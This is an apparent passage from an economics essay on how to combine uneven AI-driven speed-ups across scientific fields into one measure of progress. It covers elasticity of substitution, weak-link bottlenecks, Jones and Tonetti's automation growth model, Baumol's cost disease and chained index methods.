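A country that scored 0.5 on life expectancy and 0.2 on both schooling and income would get 0.30 under the old formula and 0.27 under the new one. A country that scored 0.3 on everything would get 0.30 under both. William Easterly and Laura Freschi argued that the new formula made Africa look much worse than it should. The team behind the index replied, in a response that PelicanWeb reposted, that people should judge a method by its principles and not by which region it makes look worse. The Development Research Institute at New York University then applied both formulas to the same 2010 data. Its *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) reports that the new formula sizeably lowered the results of countries with low scores, a disproportionate number of them in sub-Saharan Africa.

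Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, objected that the new formula greatly reduced the implicit weight on longevity in poor countries compared with rich ones, even though the official weights stayed at one-third each. It also valued extra schooling at many times its economic return. For the invented country, raising any score by 0.01 added 0.0033 to the index under the old formula. Under the new one, the same rise adds 0.0018 if it is in life expectancy and 0.0045 if it is in schooling. Life expectancy counts for less because it is the country's strongest score, even though an outsider might think its people still die far too young.

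Anand calls this criticism compelling, but Ravallion's proposed replacement also has a weakness. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* finds that the alternative indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but rank countries less sensibly.

The same check works for an index of speed-ups. In the five-field example with equal weights, if the index uses the arithmetic mean, one extra baseline year of mathematics offsets the loss of one baseline year of experimental physics. With the geometric mean, it takes 40 extra years of mathematics, which is the ratio of the two speed-ups, and with the harmonic mean it takes 1,600, the square of that ratio. For biomedicine in place of experimental physics, the figures are 1, 15 and 225. All of these figures apply to small changes around the present speeds.

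None of these figures measures the worth of physics or mathematics. They come from the formulas and how fast each field progressed. An expert who finds 1 too low and 1,600 absurd may settle on the geometric mean as a compromise, but would still have to justify 40 and explain why the figure would have been 20 if mathematics had sped up only half as much.

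## Fields that hold back the rest

The averages described so far combine the fields' speed-ups but do not account for whether one field needs another. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some fields will be slow, but argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the overall rate of progress is an average across fields, so large gains in some can make up for small gains in others. Taken to its limit, this argument implies that a decade could count as a century of progress even if medicine and particle physics made no progress at all.

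Economists who study "weak links" would object that if a total needs every one of its parts, the scarcest part limits it, however plentiful the others become. The economist Michael Kremer called this the O-ring theory in 1993, after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post on the blog Conversable Economist by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, compares this to a car. Some of its parts might withstand 300 miles an hour, but the car can go only as fast as its weakest part allows.

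Both views are special cases of one formula, and they differ in the elasticity of substitution they assume between fields.

### Combining what the fields have reached

Economists often combine parts into a total with a formula that includes the elasticity of substitution, σ:

total level = [w₁L₁^ρ + w₂L₂^ρ + … + wₙLₙ^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

L₁ is the level the first field has reached, w₁ is its weight, and so on. Every level starts at 1, so the total does too. If the fields are perfect substitutes, ρ is 1 and the total is the arithmetic mean of the levels. The total approaches the geometric mean as σ approaches 1, equals the harmonic mean when σ is 0.5, and approaches the lowest level as σ approaches zero.

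These are the same averages as before, now applied to what the fields have accumulated instead of how fast they moved. This suits the question better, because a biologist who needs a microscope depends on the microscopes that exist, not on how fast optics advanced that year.

Using levels instead of speed-ups requires an assumption about how much a field's level rises in a baseline year. Suppose it rises by 1.25% in every field, the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse use for productivity. A field that completes n baseline years then reaches a level of e^(0.0125n). In the five-field example, mathematics ends the decade at 1,808 times its starting level, computer science at 43 times, materials and chemistry at 2.7 times, biomedicine at 1.65 times and experimental physics at 1.21 times. Dividing the natural logarithm of the total by 0.0125 converts the total back into baseline years.

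| Elasticity of substitution between fields | Baseline years in the decade, equal weights | Baseline years in the decade, panel's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 473 | 305 |
| 1 | 207 | 103.5 |
| 0.5 | 80.5 | 61 |
| 0.3 | 53 | 49 |
| 0 (only the slowest field counts) | 15 | 15 |

With equal weights, the decade brings almost five centuries of progress if the fields are perfect substitutes, but less than one century if σ is 0.5. It brings one century when σ is about 0.61. Under the invented expert panel's weights, it brings less than a century whenever σ is below about 0.96.

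The 207 in the second row equals the arithmetic mean of the speed-ups, 20.7, times ten years. The two match because a field's baseline years are proportional to the logarithm of its level, so averaging the years is the same as taking the geometric mean of the levels. An ordinary average of speed-ups therefore treats *baseline years* as perfect substitutes but *levels* as having an elasticity of substitution of 1. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument requires only an elasticity of about 1, the value their growth model assumes between thinking and equipment. It doesn't depend on the extreme assumption in the first row, where mathematics alone makes up 97% of the total.

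The harmonic mean of the speed-ups, 4.6, would give 46 baseline years, well below the 80.5 from the harmonic mean at σ = 0.5. The first mean measures how long it takes to work through a fixed list of research, and the second measures how much the fields' accumulated results are worth together.

The result also depends on the assumed growth rate. If each baseline year raised a field's level by only 0.31%, the same five fields would give 147 baseline years at σ = 0.5, and the decade would pass. Slower growth keeps the levels closer together, so the slow fields hold back the total less. Mathematics has no natural unit, so any figure for its level is a judgement, which brings back the choice of scale that baseline years seemed to remove.

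### The most that fast fields can achieve

Suppose some fields make no progress at all, and their combined weight is w. All the others reach a level L. The total is

[w + (1 − w)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. Unlimited progress in the fast fields removes their term from the formula, and what remains is

highest possible total = (1/w)^(σ/(1 − σ))

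At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, so if the stalled fields hold 40% of the weight, the total can never exceed 1/0.4 = 2.5 times its starting level. The decade can therefore bring at most ln 2.5 / 0.0125 = 73 baseline years of progress, even if the other fields solve all their problems. A century of baseline progress would require a 3.49-fold rise, which is possible only if the stalled fields hold less than 1/3.49, or about 29%, of the weight.

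The cap depends heavily on the elasticity:

| Elasticity | Most baseline years possible if stalled fields hold 40% | Stalled weight above which a century is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18 | 0.7% |
| 0.3 | 31 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 73 | 29% |
| 0.75 | 220 | 66% |
| 0.9 | 660 | 87% |

At σ = 1, even a field with a small weight can raise the total without limit. At σ = 0.3, a stalled field with 6% of the weight makes a century of progress impossible. Whether σ is 0.3 or 0.75 can therefore matter more than any disagreement about weights or speed-ups.

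With equal weights, biomedicine and experimental physics together have 40% of the weight in the example. If both had made no progress, the decade would count as 196 baseline years at σ = 1 and 59 at σ = 0.5. If both had kept their ordinary pace, they would still have completed ten baseline years, which would raise the cap at σ = 0.5 slightly, from 73 to 83.

One slow field need not keep the total below 100 baseline years. If only experimental physics were slow, with a speed-up of 1.5 and a fifth of the weight, unlimited progress in the other four fields would bring the total to 144 baseline years at σ = 0.5. The example falls short of 100 because materials and biomedicine are also below tenfold. Unlimited progress in mathematics and computer science would raise its total only from 80.5 baseline years to 82. Raising the speed-up in experimental physics from 1.5 to 6.7 would bring the total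 to 100 on its own, as would raising the speed-up in biomedicine from 4 to 12.4.

### Unlimited software

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same reasoning to the whole economy. (Charles Jones is not the Jones whose model of research tasks appeared earlier.) They ask what would happen if AI did everything that software now does, at infinite productivity. If software's share of national income is s, income rises by a factor of

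(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The same cap applies here, with 1 − s as the weight of everything that doesn't improve. Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited software would make the country about 2% richer if σ is 0.5, and less than 1% richer at their preferred 0.3. Making all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, infinitely productive would raise income by about 19% at σ = 0.3 (they round it to 18%). Conversable Economist reports that a later essay by Charles Jones uses a cognitive share of 50% and again finds a gain of 19%, which is what the formula gives for σ = 0.2.

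These seemingly low figures have a precedent. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that people today have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Someone still has to decide what to compute. However, the calculation behind these figures holds everything else fixed, and the gain would be larger if unlimited software helped engineers automate other tasks. The rest of Jones and Tonetti's model is about that process.

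The software case also explains why a field's share of spending can be a good guide to the effect of small gains and a bad guide to the effect of large ones. Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978, says that in an efficient economy, a small productivity gain in one industry raises total productivity by the gain times the industry's sales as a share of national income, whatever the elasticity of substitution. If software becomes 10% better, the theorem gives a 0.19% gain in income, and the full formula with σ = 0.5 gives 0.18%.

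The theorem and the formula diverge for large changes. If software became a million times better, applying the theorem's 2% share to the whole change would give a 32% rise in income, while the formula gives only 2%. Each further improvement is worth less as software becomes abundant, so the initial share soon overstates software's importance.

In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, Baqaee and Farhi (2019) derived a correction to Hulten's theorem. It depends on elasticities of substitution, which industries supply which others, and how easily labour and capital can move between them. When an input is hard to replace, a shortage of it lowers output by more than its share suggests, and an abundance raises output by less. They found that allowing for this roughly tripled the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks.

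In the simpler formula for fields, the first correction is

growth of total ≈ weighted average of growth + (ρ/2) × variance of growth across fields

where growth means the change in the logarithm of each level. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, so half of the variance comes off the average. In the first year of the example's decade, the average alone gives 20.7 baseline years of progress and the corrected figure is 17.7, close to the exact 17.9. Over the whole decade, however, the correction would turn 207 baseline years into minus 98, which is nonsense. Changes this large need the full formula.

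The full formula also shows that slow fields hold back the total more as time passes. At σ = 0.5, the total gains 17.9 baseline years in the first year and only 4.1 in the tenth, although no field has slowed down. An index of speed-ups could therefore do very well in a short trial and still be a poor guide to the decade.

### Jones and Tonetti's model of growth

Jones and Tonetti model what happens as machines take over more tasks, which a calculation with fixed shares can't show. In their model, producing anything requires many tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3. Either people or machines can do a task, and firms switch to machines once they become cheaper than people.

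Automating a task brings almost no gain at first, since at that point a machine and a person cost the same. The gain comes later, because machines improve much faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in American private business since 1950, machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the sector's productivity growth would have been lost. Improving machines at the tasks they already did would have helped less and less, and the tasks left to people would have held back everything else.

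The weakest part of this history is the measure of automation. Jones and Tonetti used OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI tool, to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when firms automated them. They call this measurement "heroic". The estimated share of private-business tasks that are automated rises from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If the true automation rate were half as high, the minimum gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1.

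For the future, they add a feedback loop. New ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, the economy produces more, and some of the extra output pays for research that produces more ideas. They run the model with two sets of values:

- In the first, AI continues the historical pattern, and machines improve as they have across private business.
- In the second, AI breaks with the past, and machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap over people is 9.5 points a year.

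In the first simulation, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than under constant growth. In the second, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people.

Infinite income is obviously not a forecast, but it shows that the feedback loop eventually overpowers the weak links. How long this takes depends on the parameters, and Jones and Tonetti summarise them in a quantity they call Φ:

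Φ ≈ (0.5% + x/(1 − σ)) / 3%

Here 0.5% is the yearly improvement in people's own productivity, 3% is the economy's initial growth including population, and x is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. With x at 1.7%, the private-business value, Φ is just under 1, and growth rises over a century or more towards a high but steady rate. With x at 4%, the value for computers, Φ is about 2. A higher σ would also raise Φ, to 1.3 by this approximation if σ is 0.5 and x is still 1.7%.

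In the simulations, growth explodes if machines eventually take over every task. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. In the first simulation, the paths look the same for the next 75 years, so nobody could tell from the early decades which one the economy was on.

At 2% a year, a century of ordinary American growth would multiply income per person by 7.4. Achieving the same increase in a decade would take growth of 20% a year. The first simulation does not come close to that rate within the lifetime of anyone alive today. The second includes such a decade, but it begins in the 2040s, and the speed-up in 2040 is about fivefold.

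These figures come from version 0.4 of the paper, dated March 2026 and labelled preliminary, and they have changed with each version. According to Balsinde's summary of the event, *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the main message of a talk that February was that explosive growth might come with a 75-year delay. Jones's slides from 1 May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), show slightly faster growth in the first scenario and considerably faster growth in the second, which he now calls "Moore's Law Everywhere". Bayesian Investor, a blog by an investor who heard him speak, reports growth rising to 13% by 2040 in that scenario and an elasticity of 0.2, so a later version seems to combine stronger bottlenecks with faster machines.

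### Objections to the slow forecasts

Critics mostly accept the arithmetic of weak links but dispute how long the links will stay weak. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. On this view, the elasticity stops mattering once people are no longer the weak link, so the important question is when general-purpose robots will arrive. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that they think people will do for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outdo people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks the economy needs for growth. The data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, before general-purpose AI could have affected them much.

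The objection relies on a forecast that general-purpose robots would spread quickly. The forecast has little evidence behind it and conflicts with how slowly physical work has been automated so far. Jones cites the example of self-driving cars, which have taken more than twenty years to develop since a well-known competition in 2005. But the objection correctly identifies a limit of the model, because data on specialised machines can't show how quickly a general-purpose one would spread.

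Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, raises a different problem. The model has one stock of ideas, which improves machines at every task by a common rule, but in practice companies would have strong incentives to work on the tasks holding them back. The model also has no separate stock of ideas about AI, so it can't represent AI systems that improve themselves. It leaves out AI workers whose number grows with investment, and machines that make a person better at a task without replacing them. Coey adds that AI might change the model's parameters, for example by making it easier for scientists to combine earlier ideas.

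If experimental physics held back the rest, governments and companies would have good reason to move money and people there. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) supports the general idea with an economic model in which machines improve by collecting data. In the model, capital flows towards the tasks with the least data when tasks are hard to substitute for each other. But moving resources to a slow field helps only if they speed it up. More money could get a second particle accelerator built sooner, but it couldn't shorten the follow-up in a drug trial.

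Jones and Tonetti's second simulation partly answers the criticism about pace, since every machine in it improves as quickly as computers have and the explosion still doesn't come for decades. It doesn't answer Coey's criticism about directed effort, because improvement is still just as undirected. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building a model that includes them.

The review *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) objected that sceptics of rapid growth who expected bottlenecks rarely calculated how much growth those bottlenecks would allow. Jones and Tonetti have now made that calculation, so their critics can dispute specific numbers. Other models give more optimistic results. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes one with a network of linked innovations, in which growth can still explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

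Bayesian Investor and Jones disagree mainly about when machines will be able to do the work. By contrast, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that forecasts by economists and other experts differed primarily because the experts disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how quickly AI would improve. Better evidence on AI capabilities alone would therefore not settle the disagreement among these experts.

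### Whether the elasticity applies to fields of science

Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3 comes from studies of how easily firms replace workers with equipment. One analysis of many such studies puts this elasticity at 0.3, and two recent papers put it between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower, because part of the measured substitution comes from machines taking over whole tasks. They also point out that computers' share of American business income has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% now, despite the enormous growth in computing power, as one would expect if people can't easily use more computing in place of other things.

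This is good evidence that tasks in a business are complements, but weak evidence that fields of science are. A firm needs its inputs every day, so a shortage stops production, whereas a field that stalls keeps everything it has already discovered. Chemists could go on using quantum mechanics for decades even if physicists discovered nothing more, and many medicines don't need any recent mathematics. Fields also serve different purposes, so a delayed cancer trial doesn't make it less useful to learn how galaxies formed.

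But fields do depend on each other. Biologists used X-ray crystallography, a technique from physics, to find most of the protein structures known from experiments. AlphaFold, an advance in computer science, learned from well over 100,000 structures determined by this and other experimental methods. Without those experiments, a decade of machine learning would have produced much less.

But progress in computer science has also replaced some experimental work. With AlphaFold, a biologist can now often use a predicted protein shape instead of spending months measuring one. The elasticity between two fields can therefore change over time, and may be low while a method is being developed and higher afterwards.

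Citations give the broadest evidence of dependence between fields. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016), in *Innovation Network*, used the citations in 1.8 million American patents to map which areas of technology build on which others. Growth in patenting in the areas a technology drew on strongly predicted its own later patenting. A slowdown in one area should therefore eventually slow the areas that build on it.

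Citations don't give a value for σ, because a citation shows that an inventor used an earlier result, not what the inventor would have done without it. Two fields could cite each other often and still have good alternatives, and a field that depends on physics instruments could rarely cite physics because its researchers take the instruments for granted. Economists have no standard estimate of the elasticity of substitution between scientific fields comparable to those for labour and capital. Researchers could get evidence by studying interruptions, such as a long shutdown of an X-ray facility, and measuring how much the output of neighbouring fields fell and how quickly scientists there found alternatives.

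Until someone does this, an index that depends on σ should use a range of values for it. With equal weights, values from 0.3 to 1 give 53 to 207 baseline years in the example. Narrowing the range by borrowing the 0.3 from studies of firms would be misleading.

A slow field is a bottleneck only if faster progress there would noticeably increase progress in other fields or the benefits they bring. Experimental physics has the lowest speed-up in the example, but that alone doesn't make it a bottleneck. Asking researchers which missing results, data or instruments are delaying them would be a better test than looking for the lowest number in the table. The single σ in the formula can't separate slow fields from bottlenecks because it treats every pair of fields alike, whereas biomedicine might depend heavily on chemistry and hardly at all on topology.

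### Knowledge gained and benefit delivered

Part of the dispute disappears once it is clear whether the total is supposed to measure the knowledge gained in a decade or the benefit people receive from that knowledge.

Knowledge in different fields accumulates largely independently, which favours an elasticity of substitution between fields of 1 or more. For example, a theorem becomes knowledge as soon as someone proves it, regardless of progress in biology. The main exceptions are fields where one group has to test what another proposes. Theories of dark matter that nobody can check are only proposals, and a thousand of them might add little more to knowledge than ten.

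Outside drug development too, benefits usually depend on advances in several fields in turn. The mathematics behind CT scanning dates from 1917, when Johann Radon showed how to reconstruct an object from its projections, but hospitals got the scanners only in the 1970s, after engineers had built suitable detectors and computers.

Some of the delays come from outside science. A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its final trial results. One possible reason is a rule that requires at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. Ten times as much research would not have shortened that delay. MacAskill and Moorhouse use examples like this to argue that society may struggle to keep up with fast progress. The examples also show why a century's worth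 of discoveries need not bring benefits on the same scale.

So a person could, without contradiction, accept 207 baseline years as a measure of the knowledge gained in the example and 80.5 as a rough measure of the benefit delivered. MacAskill and Moorhouse's broad definition of technological progress fits the first figure. Amodei's prediction is closer to the second if readers take it as a promise about health.

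Benefits don't always have low elasticities, though. People could gain a lot from better software and education while medicine stood still, and a cheap way to prevent a disease makes a cure less necessary. National income is also an incomplete measure of benefit. Conversable Economist suggests that health gains from AI research might matter more to people than the extra output. If AI gave everyone several more decades of healthy life while the economy grew at 2.5%, the growth rate would leave out most of the benefit.

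Weak links can also cause harm to come sooner than benefit. Jones notes that a benefit requires most of the links in a chain to work, while breaking one link can do great damage. An AI system that was superhuman only at software engineering might add little to national income, but a malicious user could use it to break into the systems of a bank or a virology laboratory.

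## Updating the weights as fields grow at different speeds

Weights describe what a year's progress in each field is worth when they are set, and a decade of very uneven progress can make them out of date. In the five-field example, mathematics completes 600 baseline years. The 600th is probably worth less than the first, if only because other fields could not put new theorems to use that quickly. Keeping the starting weights leaves this decline out of the index.

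Economists face the same problem when they track prices and output. Their oldest solution is a fixed basket of goods. Diewert (2013), in *The Early History of Price Index Research*, traces it to William Fleetwood, an English clergyman, who compared what the same goods cost an Oxford student in 1460 and 1707. The method is simple, but it works only while the basket resembles what people buy.

### Old weights, new weights and linked weights

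Suppose there are two fields with equal starting weights. One grows 30% a year and the other 1%, so after ten years the first is at 13.8 times its starting level and the second at 1.10 times. Suppose also that the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is 0.5. The formula used for slow fields then implies that each field's share of the total changes over time:

current share = wL^ρ / (sum of wL^ρ over all fields), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

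where w is the field's starting weight and L its level. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, and the fast field's share falls from 50% to 7%.

An index maker could handle this in several ways:

- Keep the first year's weights, which values every unit of progress at what it was worth at the start.
- Use the last year's weights, which values everything at what it is worth at the end.
- Average the two, either by taking the geometric mean of the two results (the Fisher index) or by averaging each field's first and last shares and applying them to its proportional growth (the Törnqvist index).
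- Set new weights every year, calculate each year's growth with them, and multiply the yearly results together. This is a chained index.

The table also includes a rule that gives each field half of the total's proportional growth throughout. The table shows the results in baseline years, at 1.25% growth a year, so a century corresponds to a 3.49-fold rise.

| Rule | Rise over the decade | Baseline years |
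|---|---|---|
| First-year weights | 7.4-fold | 161 |
| Constant shares of growth | 3.9-fold | 109 |
| Fisher index of first and last years | 3.0-fold | 87 |
| Törnqvist index of first and last years | 2.3-fold | 66 |
| New weights every year, linked | 2.0-fold | 57 |
| Last-year weights | 1.2-fold | 14 |

The decade counts as a century of progress under the first two rules but not under the others. The linked index and the formula both give a 2.0-fold rise. The constant shares would be right if σ were 1. The first-year and last-year results differ so much because a unit of the fast field's output is worth as much as a unit of the slow field's at the start, but only 1/156 as much at the end.

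Linking helps because shares change little within a year, so it matters less which year's weights the index uses. But using only the shares at the start of each year gives a 2.3-fold rise, because those weights are always slightly out of date and so favour the fast field. The 2.0 in the table comes from averaging the shares at the start and end of each year.

Fixed weights can also make a slowdown in progress look like an acceleration. With the weights of the middle year, the two-field total rises 1.25-fold in the first five years and 1.64-fold in the next five, while the linked index rises 1.64-fold and then 1.25-fold. In *Productivity Growth and the New Economy*, Nordhaus (2002) explains that an output index with fixed weights tends to grow more slowly than a chained one before the year its weights come from, and faster afterwards. He calls the switch to chained weights, together with the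 removal of this drift, a major advance in measuring productivity.

The choice also matters in economic statistics. Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2019), in *Quantity Measurement, Balanced Growth, and Welfare in Multi–Sector Growth Models*, compare the Fisher index, which the American national accounts use, with measuring all output in units of one good, as economic models commonly do. They find that the two methods give considerably different GDP figures, and that the Fisher index captures a slowdown that comes from the changing mix of industries.

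### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol explained that slowdown in 1967. A Mozart string quartet takes four players about as long to perform as it did in the 1780s, while factory workers produce far more per hour. The players' pay still has to keep up with pay elsewhere, or they would find other jobs. Concerts therefore become more expensive compared with manufactured goods, and if audiences keep coming, concerts take a larger share of spending. As activities like this make up more of the economy, overall productivity growth slows, even if no industry has slowed down. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

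The fast activity loses share for the opposite reason. As its output becomes abundant, the value of each unit falls proportionally more than the quantity rises. In the two-field case, the fast field ends the decade with 12.5 times as much output relative to the slow one, but the relative value of each unit has fallen by a factor of 156.

This happens only if σ is below 1. If σ were 2, the fast field's share would rise from 50% to 78%, and the total would rise 5.7-fold instead of 2.0-fold. Holding the shares constant would then understate progress, because it gives only a 3.9-fold rise.

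Nordhaus separates the effect of changing shares from the growth of the industries themselves:

growth of total = sum of (base-year share × growth) + sum of ((current share − base-year share) × growth)

He calls the second sum the Baumol effect. (For productivity, he adds a third term to account for workers moving between industries that produce different amounts per hour.) In the tenth year of the two-field case, the first sum is 15.5% and the Baumol effect is −11.8 percentage points, so the total grows by only 3.7%.

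The evidence from American industries supports the mechanism. Nordhaus (2011), in *Baumol's Diseases*, found that from 1948 to 2001 technologically stagnant industries had rising relative prices and declining relative output. The fall in output did not fully offset the rise in prices, so their share of the economy grew, as an elasticity between 0 and 1 predicts. This shift tended to lower overall productivity growth.

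A sector can take up much more of real output, which excludes price changes, without taking up more of people's income. Information technology's share of American business income has fallen since about 2000, which Charles Jones attributes to rapid price declines. Nordhaus calculated that machinery, electrical equipment, telecommunications and software together rose from 2.9% of real GDP in 1977 to 10.6% in 2000. The two measures cover different industries and periods, so they can't be compared directly.

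Jones also gives an example from medicine. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Reading scans is only one of their tasks, and automating it can make the others more valuable.

Scientific results have no market prices, so an index maker can't look up how much less a theorem is worth when theorems become more plentiful, and would have to ask the expert panel about its trade-offs between fields again every year. Research budgets are a poor substitute for prices because funders might move money to slow fields, where progress is scarce, or to fast ones, where a dollar achieves more. Like the estimates for firms, the evidence about industries may not apply to fields of science.

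### From the rate at each moment to the total for a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument about average rates of progress applies to one moment at a time. In a footnote to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they concede that these rates do not translate directly into productivity growth over longer periods, because a sector that becomes more productive can shrink if demand for its products rises little when prices fall. Another footnote gives the example of agriculture, which employed a large part of the American workforce in 1900 and now produces less than 1% of GDP.

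The five-field example shows how much this concession can matter. If the weights start equal, every field keeps its speed-up for the whole decade, and σ is 0.5, the fields' shares change as follows.

| Field | Speed-up | Share at the start | Share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60 | 20% | 0.03% |
| Computer science | 30 | 20% | 1.3% |
| Materials and chemistry | 8 | 20% | 20% |
| Biomedicine | 4 | 20% | 33% |
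| Experimental physics | 1.5 | 20% | 45% |

The average speed-up starts at 20.7, falls below 10 after about two and a half years, and ends at 4.0. Because the shares shift in this way, the decade brings 80.5 baseline years at this elasticity, not the 207 calculated for σ = 1.

The footnote makes no difference if σ is 1, because the shares then stay constant. At lower elasticities, MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument works only if the slow fields speed up enough to keep the average high as the weights move towards them.

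### When the order of events changes the total

Linking yearly results creates a new problem, because the index can then depend on the order in which fields advance. Suppose geology and astronomy each advance fourfold over a decade. In one history, geology makes all its progress in the first five years and astronomy in the next five. In the other, astronomy goes first. In both histories, geology has a weight of 70% and astronomy 30% for the first five years, and then the weights swap.

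If geology goes first, the linked total rises by a factor of 4^0.7 × 4^0.7, or 7.0. If astronomy goes first, it rises by a factor of 4^0.3 × 4^0.3, or 2.3. The start and end points are the same in both cases, and each field advances fourfold, yet neither total does. If the fields had advanced together, each doubling in each half of the decade, the linked total would have risen fourfold. Economists call an index like this path-dependent.

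The example uses extreme timing, but fields might well grow one after another in an AI-assisted decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that AI will first reassign people to run more experiments, and that robots will automate the experiments later. Fields that depend on reasoning could therefore advance years before fields that depend on laboratory work.

Hulten (1973), in *Divisia index numbers*, worked out when the order makes no difference. A Divisia index is a chained index taken to its limit, with weights that change continuously:

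growth of total = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ

where s is each field's current share and g its current growth rate. Adding up this growth over the decade gives the total. As he restates the result in *Growth Accounting* (2009), the total is independent of the path if two conditions hold:

- There is an underlying function that turns the levels of all the fields into a total, and the weights come from that function. He calls it a potential function, by analogy with physics. The height of a hill is a potential function for walkers, because the height they gain between two points doesn't depend on the route.
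- The function is homothetic, or in some applications linearly homogeneous. Homothetic means that the shares depend only on the proportions between the fields. If every field doubles, the trade-offs between them stay the same. Linearly homogeneous also requires the total to double.

The formula with σ meets both conditions, so the two-field case gives a 2.0-fold rise whichever field advances first. The geology and astronomy example does not meet both. If the weights changed because people changed their minds about what mattered, no single function produces them. If they changed because people start to care more about astronomy once science as a whole reaches a certain level, a consistent set of preferences can exist, but it is not homothetic. The totals are 7.0 and 2.3 in both cases.

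For compression claims, this means a single rate of scientific progress exists only if all fields' results can be combined into one total in a stable way. Otherwise, "a century of progress" has no fixed size. The same hundred years of ordinary science could yield different totals depending on which discoveries came first, and an AI-assisted decade in which every field completed exactly 100 baseline years might not count as exactly a century.

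Nobody has shown that science meets these conditions, and the second one is doubtful. Richer societies may well care more about health relative to other kinds of progress, which would make the weights depend on how far science and the economy have already advanced. An index for science alone also needs what Hulten calls separability, which means that the trade-off between two fields must not depend on anything outside the index. For example, the value of a new drug compared with a new theorem would have to be the same whether or not hospitals had enough nurses to give the drug to patients. Hulten calls the equivalent condition for an index of different types of labour very restrictive.

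He also warns against building an index of innovation by listing plausible ingredients, such as patents, engineers, citations and research spending. Without an underlying function, the analyst has no principled way to choose the ingredients or the weights, and may count the same thing twice. The warning applies to lists of scientific fields too, but following it would rule out most indices that people find useful. When the conditions fail, he offers more practical advice: estimate the underlying function statistically, or accept that the index may have more than one possible value.

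Comparing only the first and last years still involves an unstated assumption about the path between them. *Divisia price and quantity indices* (2005), a review of the theory, finds that every index comparing two periods is equivalent to a continuous index along some particular path. Calculating the total along the actual path and a few plausible alternatives is better. If the totals are close, a single rate is a reasonable approximation.

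### Fields that appear, merge or vanish

New fields can emerge over a century. Computer science hardly existed in 1925, so an index of the last century that kept its 1925 weights would leave out digital computers and the internet, or credit them to other fields. Fleetwood's basket had the same limitation, because a student in 1460 couldn't have bought an English printed book.

Economists usually treat a better version of a good as more of the old one. If shops sell both versions at the same time and the new one costs 50% more, one unit of the new good counts as 1.5 units of the old. When the two never overlap, economists estimate the difference in quality from features such as a computer's speed and memory. These adjustments can change the results a lot. Before adopting the second method, American statisticians assumed that computer prices were constant, which, according to Nordhaus, overstated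 the true change in price by around 20% a year.

Official figures still miss much of the benefit of new goods. Hulten cites Nordhaus's study of the history of lighting, which argues that official price and output data "miss the most important technological revolutions in economic history". He also cites a 1996 commission, which found that missed quality improvements made American consumer price inflation look 0.6 percentage points a year too high. Output growth would then look too low by the same amount, which compounds to a factor of 1.8 over a century. If AI creates new fields faster than people did, an index that misses the new fields' value will understate progress more in the AI-assisted decade than in the baseline.

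A chained index can include a new field from its second year, when there is growth to measure, but this counts the field's appearance as no progress. In the formula with σ, by contrast, a field at level zero makes the whole total zero when σ is below 1, so the appearance of any new field would count as infinite progress.

One solution is to place a new field inside an older one, where its results can more easily replace existing ones. Let σ′ be the elasticity of substitution within the older field, and suppose it is above 1. If the new branch accounts for a share n of the older field's value when it appears, and the other branches haven't changed, the formula gives

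rise in the older field's level = (1/(1 − n))^(σ′/(σ′ − 1))

For a branch with a 20% share, that is worth 18 baseline years to the older field if the branches are perfect substitutes, 27 if σ′ is 3, and 36 if σ′ is 2. Each baseline year again raises the level by 1.25%. The estimate is sensitive to σ′, but any of these figures is more plausible than zero or infinity.

The new branch's own speed-up is harder to define because it depends on a baseline path. If researchers would have founded the field 50 years later without AI, its founding represents 50 baseline years, but the 50 could only be a historian's guess. A field that studies AI systems might never have appeared on the baseline path, which would make its speed-up infinite or undefined. Counting its results within computer science avoids this problem.

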